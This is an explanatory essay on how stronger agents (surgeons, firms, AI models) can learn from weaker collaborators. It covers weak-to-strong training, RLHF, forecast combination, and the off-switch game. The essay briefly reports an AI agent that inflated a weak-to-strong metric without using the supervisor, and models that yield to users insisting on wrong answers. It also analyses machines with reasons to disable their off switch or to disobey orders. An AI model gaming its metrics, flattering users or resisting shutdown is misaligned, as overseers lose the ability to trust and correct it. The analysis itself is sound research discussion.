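# When stronger agents learn from weaker collaborators: evidence from people, firms and AI systems

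## What it means for a stronger agent to learn from a weaker one

A more capable person, firm or AI model can sometimes improve by learning what a less capable one knows. Senior professionals do this when they listen to juniors, and large firms do it when they pick up know-how from smaller partners. AI developers rely on something similar when they train a model on judgements from people or smaller models that perform worse than it does. This learning can fail if the less capable partner is wrong or the more capable one ignores it. Statisticians, psychologists, management scholars and machine-learning researchers have each studied part of this subject, mostly without reading one another's work.

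*The Other Side* (Vincent, 2003) discusses a case from a teaching hospital in which a woman was under anaesthetic for an operation to remove one side of the vulva, where a biopsy had found an early cancer. The trainee had just read in her chart that the positive biopsy came from the left. As he prepared to cut there, the attending surgeon (the senior doctor in charge) stopped him and pointed him to the right. The trainee objected, citing the chart, but gave way when the surgeon said he remembered taking the biopsies from the right. The next day the head of pathology found no cancer in the removed tissue. The surgeon denied any error and insisted that the biopsies had the wrong labels. At a later check-up he took a sample from the left side, which contained cancer, and the patient had a second operation.

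The surgeon was presumably better than the trainee at nearly everything the operation required, but the trainee was right about which side to cut.

### Stronger on average, wrong on some items

The stronger party is the one with the higher average performance on the task in question, and the weaker party is the one with the lower. An average leaves room for exceptions. Here are two parties answering the same ten questions:

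| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 8 |
| Weaker | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 6 |

The stronger party alone is right on items 6 to 8, and the weaker party alone is right on item 9. The stronger party scores 8 if it ignores the weaker one and 6 if it gives way on all four items. It scores 9 if it can tell that item 9 is the only one on which it should give way.

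The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the stronger party can gain anything from the weaker one. Suppose the weaker party had missed item 9 and got item 8 right instead. Both totals would stay the same, but the weaker party would have nothing to offer. The difference is in the error correlation, which is how far two parties tend to err in the same direction on the same items.

A weaker AI model can solve some problems that a stronger one misses, although models tend to fail on the same problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same puzzles from a website where hobbyists set problems for one another. On the 193 puzzles that every model completed, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved 148. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, solved 127, including 18 that GPT-6.1 missed. Some of those 18 are probably luck, because when the researchers ran the same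 model twice on the same puzzles, 9 to 13 results changed from solved to unsolved and 9 to 13 changed the other way. The models' failures also overlapped. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the puzzles overall, but 73% of the ones that GPT-6.1 failed.

### Learning, and three things that are not learning

Here, a stronger agent learns from a weaker one when it takes something from the weaker agent and performs better afterwards, including when the weaker agent is absent.

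Discounting means giving another's input less weight than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists measure this weight with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has moved 10 of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. Whether that is discounting depends on how accurate the adviser is, and for a poor adviser 0.25 may be too much. Over-acceptance means giving input more weight than its accuracy warrants, as the stronger party in the table would do if it gave way on items 6, 7 and 8.

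One bad outcome cannot show that either error was made. Overruling trainees may be a sensible policy if they are usually wrong, even though some will turn out to be right. But this surgeon's decision is hard to defend because the trainee cited a document that anyone in the room could have checked. Vincent comments that a conflict between memory and a written record should always be treated as a warning sign.

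The stronger party can also defer without learning, adopting the weaker one's answer for the case at hand but being no different the next time. If the surgeon had simply gone along and cut on the left, the patient would have been spared an operation, but the surgeon might still have trusted his memory over the chart a week later.

Most studies measure performance while the help is present, so it is easy to mistake help for learning. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017), radiographers, who normally operate the scanners, marked possible nodules on lung scans. Four experienced radiologists then accepted, amended or rejected each mark and searched for anything missed. On average, the radiologists found 77.5% of nodules when reading alone and 90.8% with the marks. False alarms also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.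 One radiologist's rate went from 0.47 to 1.38, which suggests that this reader, at least, accepted too many marks. The two conditions used different scans, and nobody tested whether the radiologists later found more nodules unaided, so the gain is evidence that the marks helped but not that the radiologists learned from them.

Rank and training do not determine who is weaker. The radiographers had to reach the same 80% sensitivity on a test set as the radiologists, and in earlier work some radiographers had compared well with radiologists at this one task.

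### Four steps that must all succeed

For the stronger party to learn, four things have to happen:

1. The weaker party holds something that the stronger one lacks.
2. The message carries it.
3. The receiver can tell the good input from the bad.
4. The receiver changes what it does later.

The chain fails if any of its four steps fails, so moderate reliability at each step results in low reliability overall. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

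The trainee had read the chart and told the surgeon what was in it. Many juniors don't speak up. In interviews for *Exploring human factors that affect patient safety in dentistry*, a dental assistant said: "Even when we see something wrong, we usually stay quiet unless asked directly." Seniors contribute to this silence. Vincent cites a survey in which pilots agreed almost unanimously that junior team members should question senior ones, while nearly a quarter of consultant surgeons said they should not. Still, many juniors do speak up. The review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* includes a study in which 74–78% of residents and attending physicians remembered a resident speaking up to prevent harm. However, this figure counts people who recalled at least one success, and failures may be harder to remember or admit.

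In the operating theatre, the surgeon failed to learn from the trainee's objection when he judged it, because he trusted his confident memory over the chart. He probably didn't learn from it the next day either, since a surgeon who denies making a mistake has little reason to treat the next trainee's objection differently.

### What the weaker party can supply

The trainee supplied an answer, which was left rather than right. Answers are the easiest kind of input to use and the easiest to copy blindly.

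A preference between two answers carries less information but is easier to give. Someone who could write neither of two essays may still recognise the better one. A critique identifies what is wrong with an answer and need not supply the right one, so a person can usefully object that a step in a proof doesn't follow without knowing how to repair it. The remaining form is a statement of what one wants. Which agent is more skilled hardly matters here, because people are often the best available source on their own aims, even when they are poor at achieving them.

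### Names for the problem in firms and in machine learning

Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. The term in this sense comes from Cohen and Levinthal's papers of 1989 and 1990, which van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) review in *Absorptive Capacity*. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends heavily on the firm's existing related knowledge. They also argued that a firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because it depends on how knowledge moves between them. This is one reason a firm cannot quickly acquire it by hiring experts. If they are right about prior knowledge, a stronger party should be better at telling good input from bad, although the surgeon had this advantage and did not use it.

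In reverse mentoring, a practice that General Electric made well known, a junior person teaches a senior one. *Reverse Mentoring and Intergenerational Learning in Nursing* (Madhavanprabhakaran, Francis and Labrague, 2022) gives the example of a 28-bed cancer unit that moved to fully computerised patient charts. Its youngest nurses, who were good with computers, helped their senior colleagues learn the system. The young nurses were stronger at charting, though presumably weaker at nursing. Many apparent cases of the strong learning from the weak are similar, and they stop being puzzling once the task is defined narrowly enough.

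Weak-to-strong training is harder to explain away, because both parties attempt the same task. It means training a more capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the weak supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on clean labels, which are answers that someone knows to be correct, and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels, errors included. To find the ceiling, they also trained the large model on clean labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over its weak supervisor, as a share of the gain it would show if trained on correct labels:

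$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 84%, the PGR is 18/24, or 0.75. A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. In the first experiments, students on language tasks typically recovered about half the gap.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model can outperform its weaker supervisor because it already has much of the relevant knowledge. The supervisor's job is then elicitation, which means getting the model to use what it already knows rather than teaching it something new. On this view, the supervisor may know nothing about the subject that the student doesn't, but it indicates which task to perform.

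This makes PGR an awkward measure of learning from a weaker supervisor. It compares the student with its supervisor and leaves out what the student could do before training. In the example above, suppose the large model already scored 80% before it saw any weak labels. The PGR is still 0.75, even though training lowered the model's score by two points. PGR can also rise with no contribution from the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that the company assigned to raise PGR. One agent found that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer without using the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entry.

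Ordinary users encounter this problem through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers turned to this method for goals that are hard to specify, such as being helpful. The Manning edition of the book divides the method into three stages. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores.

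Burns and colleagues consider RLHF very effective when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. When raters can't, the main risk is over-acceptance, where the model learns from bad input as well as good. The surgeon in the operating theatre could ignore the trainee, but a model in training has no comparable freedom, because the procedure reinforces whatever the raters or the reward model score highly. Training easily changes the model's later behaviour, but developers are left to separate good input from bad, or to hope that the model will generalise past its raters' mistakes.

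### Models that outperform their raters

In 2023 Burns and colleagues were writing mainly about future models, but in some fields the situation they described now exists. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to ChatGPT's free users, above those the physicians wrote, and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs.

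OpenAI nevertheless still works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, identifying failures and describing good replies. Researchers turn this feedback into criteria for measuring later models. The arrangement makes sense if physicians can recognise a better reply than they would have written, and the comparison relies on the assumption that they can. It provides less evidence about errors that no physician on the panel would notice.

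## Statistical theory: when a weaker judgement adds information

For numerical estimates, statisticians can calculate how much weight a weaker judgement deserves. Bates and Granger (1969) started this line of work in *The Combination of Forecasts*, using two sets of airline traffic forecasts. They observed that people with two forecasts usually try to find the better one and discard the other, which they thought unwise because the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may draw on variables that the better forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the variables. They warned that the second kind of difference does not always make the combination more accurate than the better forecast alone.

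*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the airline figures. For monthly passenger miles in 1953, the mean squared error was 188 for the better method and 196 for the worse one. Averaging the two forecasts reduced it to 150. In July, for example, one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. Liu and Vasnev then adjusted each average by half of the previous month's error, which reduced the mean squared error to 103. This reduction of 47 was larger than the 38 gained by adding the second forecast, so a stronger party may gain more from studying a record of its own mistakes than from asking for advice.

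### The best weight for a weaker estimate

The two airline methods were almost equally good. To see what happens when they are not, let $s$ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the stronger party's error, $w$ that of the weaker party's, and $r$ the correlation between their errors. Assume that neither party tends to guess too high or too low overall. If the stronger party puts weight $k$ on the weaker estimate and $1-k$ on its own, the mean squared error of the combination is

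$$(1-k)^2s^2 + k^2w^2 + 2k(1-k)\,r\,s\,w$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best weight, a result of Bates and Granger's that Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, examine in detail:

$$k^* = \frac{s^2 - r\,s\,w}{s^2 + w^2 - 2\,r\,s\,w}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it cannot be negative. The numerator is positive only when $r$ is below $s/w$. This $k$ is the weight of advice. An agent discounts the advice when $k$ is below $k^*$ and over-accepts it when $k$ is above $k^*$.

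Here are the results when the weaker party's typical error is twice the stronger party's ($s = 1$, $w = 2$). The stronger party alone has a mean squared error of 1.

| Error correlation $r$ | Best weight on the weaker estimate | Mean squared error at that weight | Mean squared error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
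| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

If the errors are uncorrelated and the weaker estimate's mean squared error is four times the stronger one's, the best weight on the weaker estimate is 0.2, which gives a mean squared error 20% lower than the stronger estimate alone. The weight doesn't have to be exact. Because the error is a quadratic function of the weight $k$, any weight between zero and twice the best one, here 0.4, is an improvement. A simple average uses a weight of 0.5 and has a larger error than the stronger estimate alone.

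At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker estimate adds nothing to the stronger one. An assistant who copied the expert's figure and added random mistakes would produce this correlation. In general, a noisy copy has a correlation of exactly $s/w$ with the original, and Radchenko and colleagues point out that its best weight is zero.

The airline forecasts were far from this limit. Their monthly errors had a correlation of about 0.56, while $s/w$ was about 0.98. The best weight on the worse method was therefore about 0.47, close to the equal weights of a simple average, which is why the simple average did so well.

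### What a negative weight means

At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the weaker party's estimate is minus one third. If the stronger party estimates 100 and the weaker one 130, the best combination is 90, which is below both estimates.

This is because the two parties tend to make the same mistakes, and the weaker party's are larger. If the weaker party estimates 130, something probably pushed both estimates upward, and the weaker party's further. The stronger party should therefore lower its own estimate, in this case by a third of the gap between the two. This cuts the mean squared error by 20%, the same reduction as with an independent adviser.

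This gain is hard to get in practice. If the stronger party gives the weaker judgement a weight of minus one third and the true correlation is 0.5, its mean squared error rises by a third. Radchenko and colleagues find that negative weights arise mostly where small errors in the estimated correlation change the weight a lot. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, and this often helps. But in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, choosing the cutoff from the data often worked better than fixing it at zero.

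Even positive weights are difficult to estimate. Forecasters have repeatedly found that simple averages beat weights that should be optimal. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of this research in *Forecast combinations* and note that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in a recent forecasting competition. They also explain that large gains are rare because most forecasts come from similar methods and overlapping information, so their errors seldom cancel. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports one explanation from Smith and Wallis for the success of simple averages. Estimating the weights adds error, which outweighs the benefit of weighting if the best weights are nearly equal.

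That argument doesn't apply when one party is much weaker than the other. As the table shows, the simple average can then be much worse than the stronger party's own judgement. A stronger party that knows nothing about the error correlation is safer ignoring the weaker one, although it loses any information the weaker one could have added.

### Yes/no questions and the confidence of the receiver

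Two people who disagree about a yes/no question cannot split the difference, but they can weigh their votes. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) discusses the best rule for doing so, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If voters err independently and each one's probability $p$ of being right is known, each vote should have the weight

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each voter's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* shows that adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds, which are easier to follow.

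A judge who is 90% sure of an answer has odds of 9 to 1. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) disagrees, the judge's odds fall to 9/1.5, or 6 to 1. That is still 86% confidence, so one such adviser is never enough to change the judge's answer. If five independent advisers all disagree, the judge's confidence falls to 54%. With a sixth, the odds fall to 9/1.5⁶, or about 0.8 to 1, and the judge should switch.

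The six have to be independent. If they all learned the answer from the same mistaken colleague, they count as one adviser.

A judge who is only 55% sure has odds of 1.22 to 1, and one dissenting adviser lowers these to 0.81 to 1. This judge should switch to the adviser's answer, even though the adviser is no more accurate than before. The weights therefore have to reflect confidence in the specific answer, as in the method described in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*.

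A judge's average accuracy may not show whether a weaker adviser can help. Imagine two judges who are each right 90% of the time. The first is 90% sure of every answer and gains nothing from an adviser who is right 60% of the time. The second is 98.75% sure on four fifths of the questions and 55% sure on the rest. If the second judge follows the adviser on those harder questions, accuracy on them rises from 55% to 60%, and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. This gain depends on the adviser still being right 60% of the time on the harder questions. If those questions are hard for everyone, the gain may disappear.

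The rule also assumes the judge's confidence is accurate. The surgeon who trusted his memory over the chart would have passed this test easily because he felt sure. The weights are also for combining two finished judgements, so a model still forming its own judgement from the weaker party's labels may need different ones.

### Sharing confidence and sharing evidence

People rarely tell each other their error variances. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how well pairs can perform using what they do tell each other. Two people watched two very brief displays, each with six striped patches, and each person had to choose the display in which one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others.

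Let $d$ be the true difference in contrast between the displays, positive if the odd patch is in the second and negative if it is in the first. Each person perceives $x$, which is $d$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Sensitivity is proportional to $1/\sigma$. Call the more sensitive person's sensitivity $a$ and the other's $b$, and suppose the noise is independent between them.

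If they share their evidence, each one communicates both $x$ and $\sigma$. The best combination weights each $x$ by $1/\sigma^2$, which is what the Bates and Granger formula gives when $r = 0$. The combined noise has variance $1/(a^2+b^2)$, so the pair's sensitivity is

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

This is larger than $a$ whenever $b$ is above zero. However weak the partner, the pair gains something.

If they share only their confidence, each one communicates the single number $x/\sigma$. The pair adds the two numbers and chooses the second display if the sum is positive. The average of this sum is $d(a+b)$. Each number has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The pair's sensitivity is then

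$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This exceeds $a$ only when $b/a$ is above $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. If the weaker partner is half as sensitive as the stronger one, the pair does 6% better than the stronger partner alone when they share confidence and 12% better when they share evidence. If the weaker partner is only 30% as sensitive, the pair does 8% worse when they share confidence but would still do 4% better if they shared evidence.

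The loss occurs because each person's confidence, $x/\sigma$, combines the perceived difference and the person's sensitivity in one number. High confidence can come from a clear view of a small difference or a blurred view of a large one, and the listener can't tell which. A listener who knew both sensitivities could correct for this by multiplying each person's number by that person's sensitivity, which turns $x/\sigma$ into $x/\sigma^2$. The log-odds rule also avoids the problem, because the log-odds for a target of known strength are proportional to $x/\sigma^2$.

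The experimental results fitted the confidence-sharing model. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity discussed every disagreement until they agreed on an answer. The pairs did significantly better than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display, to both or to neither, at random on each trial. Pairs did better than their better members when both displays were clear or both were noisy, but showed no reliable gain when only one was noisy. In most cases where one member was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

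Two further experiments tested the effects of talking and feedback separately. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, although they learned the correct answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk but never learned the correct answer still outperformed their better member.

In the second experiment, people could not know whose display was noisy on a given trial, so they could hardly have adjusted for it. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, made adjustment possible by giving the noise to the same person throughout and telling both members after each trial who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs could not talk but saw each other's confidence on a five-step scale. These pairs did about as well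 as their better member, though not reliably better.

So the talking pairs had the information they needed to correct for the weaker member but did not use it well. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people may feel obliged to treat a partner as an equal, or that the weaker member may want to contribute, but their data cannot separate these explanations. The scale did not always help either. When both members saw equally clear displays, pairs who only talked did better than pairs who also used the scale. The participants in the 2012 experiments were all men who knew their partners, and finding a faint patch is very different from reviewing a diagnosis or a proof. The 41% threshold depends on the model's assumptions and on this kind of task.

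Sharing confidence also fails on questions where the more confident person tends to be wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which pairs kept following their more confident member on such questions and did worse together than alone.

### When a less accurate person improves a classifier

A person and a machine may be more useful partners than two people, because they tend to make different mistakes. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 4,800 distorted pictures of objects. In the study, 145 people named the objects and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, retrained to varying degrees on distorted pictures, labelled the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two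 classifiers, or one of each.

With the correct answer controlled for, the scores of a person and a classifier correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. As a result, adding a person to a classifier could work better than adding a second classifier, even when both classifiers were more accurate than the person.

This happened only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. Lower correlation would widen the range, but Steyvers and colleagues calculate that it would still have limits at zero correlation. They also derive that a higher correlation between person and classifier reduces the pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker party's skill to the stronger's, which closely resembles the condition for numerical estimates. Above that ratio, the weaker party becomes useful for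 identifying mistakes that both make.

Their benchmark was the best pair of the same kind, either two people or two classifiers. A person outside the band may therefore still improve a single classifier's accuracy a little, though less than a second classifier would.

Including confidence made the combined judgements much more accurate. On the most distorted pictures, person–classifier pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the combining model used only their answers. Adding the person's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifier's scores instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, and a correction for the mistakes each party typically made on each kind of object, accuracy reached 74.8%. The combining model learned these corrections from pictures with known labels, but a receiver in ordinary life often lacks such labelled examples. *Confidence-weighted integration of human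 and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, measuring a model's uncertainty by how low a probability it assigns to each candidate answer.

### Testing whether an expert knows something extra

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a weaker expert can still help predict an outcome that depends on two factors. An algorithm is given the exact value of the first factor but not the second. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and judges inconsistently. The algorithm can be much more accurate, but the expert still has information about the second factor that no algorithm could learn from the first.

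Alur and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $X$ be the inputs available to the algorithm, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the expert's prediction. The expert adds nothing if $\hat{Y}$ says nothing further about $Y$ once $X$ is known:

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

To test whether an expert has information that an algorithm lacks, researchers can pair cases with identical or nearly identical inputs and swap the expert's two predictions in a random half of the pairs. They repeat the random swaps many times and count how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones. If the expert has no extra information, swapping should make no difference on average. If swapping nearly always makes the predictions worse, the expert was telling apart cases that look the same to the algorithm.

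Researchers applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need it, but their decisions were right only 55% of the time because they admitted so many others. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98% of those who needed it and been right 60% of the time.

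The score was therefore arguably the stronger party. But in 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two later had a bad outcome. In 42 of these 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. Chance would almost never produce such a result. The doctors may, for instance, have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which the score leaves out.

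The test has a weakness here, because admission can itself affect a patient's outcome. A different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, which reduces the problem. The test also does not show how to use what the doctors know. If a hospital let them overrule the score freely, it would get their extra information but also their tendency to admit nearly everyone.

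The same test works with the algorithm's prediction in place of its inputs. It then checks whether the weaker party adds anything to the stronger party's actual judgement. This version is easier to pass, because the stronger party may have overlooked something in its own data.

### Why free information should never hurt, and why it does

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent should never refuse free information. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The proof is short. Suppose the receiver has to choose an act $a$, with utility $u(a)$, and can first hear a message $m$. Then

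$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid m] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_m P(m)\,E[u(a)\mid m] \;=\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after hearing the message, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing straight away. The left side can't be smaller, because a receiver who has heard the message can still ignore it. It is larger if a possible message would change the best choice. Hearing the 60% adviser raises expected accuracy to 60% for the judge who is 55% sure, but leaves it at 90% for the judge who is 90% sure.

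Yet the pairs in Bahrami's experiments heard a partner's opinion for free and did worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the receiver expects listening to be worthwhile. That expectation is accurate only if the receiver is right about how reliable the message is. If a judge is right 90% of the time and an adviser 60%, but the judge believes the adviser is right 95% of the time, the judge will follow the adviser in every disagreement and end up right 60% of the time.

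The receiver must also remain free to ignore the message. People who feel they should compromise with a colleague have lost some of this freedom, as have language models that give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. The proof also assumes that using the message takes no time or other resources, but a senior doctor who checks every suggestion from a trainee spends time doing so. Finally, the proof assumes that the message's reliability is fixed. An adviser who learns that the receiver always listens may become less careful, or may start to say whatever leads to the decision they want.

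## Decision theory: when a stronger agent should let a weaker one decide

So far the stronger party has listened to the weaker one and then decided for itself. It can also let the weaker one decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a simple model of a machine and a person who can switch it off. The paper was motivated by safety, because a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch if being off would stop it from reaching that goal. The model also fits any other case in which an agent can leave a decision to someone else.

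### The off-switch game

The machine is considering an action. Its aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Call this worth $U$. She knows $U$ but cannot write down her preferences for the machine to read. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act straight away, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
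- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Suppose she allows the action whenever $U$ is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts, since her choice reveals whether $U$ is negative. The result requires her choice to depend on $U$. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch before a good action as before a bad one, the machine would gain nothing by waiting for it.

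Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident and thinks the range is −10 to 90, asking is only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

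### How much human error to tolerate

People make mistakes, so let the action be worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and let the person misjudge it with probability $e$. Acting yields

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$$

If the machine defers, a good action goes ahead when she judges it correctly, and a bad one goes ahead when she doesn't. Deferring therefore yields

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

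Switching off yields 0. If $p$ is above one half, acting beats switching off, and deferring beats acting only while $e$ is below $1-p$.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

A machine that acts when it is 95% sure will be wrong 5% of the time, so $1-p$ is its own error rate. In this example, it should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does on the question at hand, though that person can be weaker at nearly everything else.

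The answer changes if a bad action does more harm than a good one does good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas for the general case, in which gains and losses can differ and the person may be better at recognising good actions than bad ones. They imply that deferring beats acting when the harm she would prevent is larger, on average, than the benefit she would block. Suppose the machine is 95% sure, as before, but a bad action loses 100 instead of 10. Acting is now worth 4.5, and deferring is worth more as long as she errs less than about 34% of the time. So the machine should sometimes let a much less accurate person decide, because her veto would prevent most of the rare disasters.

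When the stakes are equal and the machine is nearly sure, even a small problem with asking can make it worse than acting without asking. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear Alice. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, asking is no longer worthwhile if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Asking may also take time or money. In the table's last row, losing 0.5 per question this way would cancel the whole gain from asking someone who never errs. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, warn that the original result assumes a single round, a rational person and free feedback, and that it can fail if these assumptions change slightly.

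Neth's further objection applies even if Alice is infallible and communication with her is clear. The theorem about free information holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. A real machine can hardly be certain that it will always update correctly, since exact updating is often too hard to compute.

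Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from waiting is

$$\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large if the machine is unsure and her decisions respond strongly to what the action is worth. The second is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would depend little on whether the car was driving badly, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

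A designer could keep a machine deferring by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But in the simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Facts and wishes

A person can judge an action better than a machine that outperforms her at almost everything, because the action's value depends on how much she cares about the outcome as well as on what the outcome will be. Even if a machine predicts the result of an operation better than the patient does, she still knows better whether an extra year of life is worth three months in hospital.

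In the off-switch game, the person knows $U$, which combines knowledge of her own preferences with knowledge of facts about the world. Each gives the machine a separate reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a machine that knew her preferences exactly might need stopping if she knew a fact it lacked. This reason should apply less often as machines get better at finding things out. Her knowledge of her own preferences remains a reason for longer, though not permanently, because the machine can learn about what she wants from what she asks for.

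### Inferring goals from imperfect orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants. The person knows her preferences but may give an order that doesn't serve them. They proved that if the second robot has a correct model of her and makes the best use of it, it does at least as well as the obedient one on average, and strictly better overall unless she always gives the best order.

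The robot learns from a weaker person's orders and ends up choosing better than she does. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, and in the long run it follows an order only if that order is the best one available. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it takes longer to reach that gain because her orders are noisier evidence.

The proof assumes that the model is correct, so Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which it wasn't. Each action had ten features, and the person's preferences were a set of weights on them. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model lacked some of the real features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

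For example, a travel assistant might model its owner as caring only about price and speed. If she orders a slow, expensive train because the seats are comfortable, the assistant can only conclude that the order was a mistake or that she likes slow, expensive travel.

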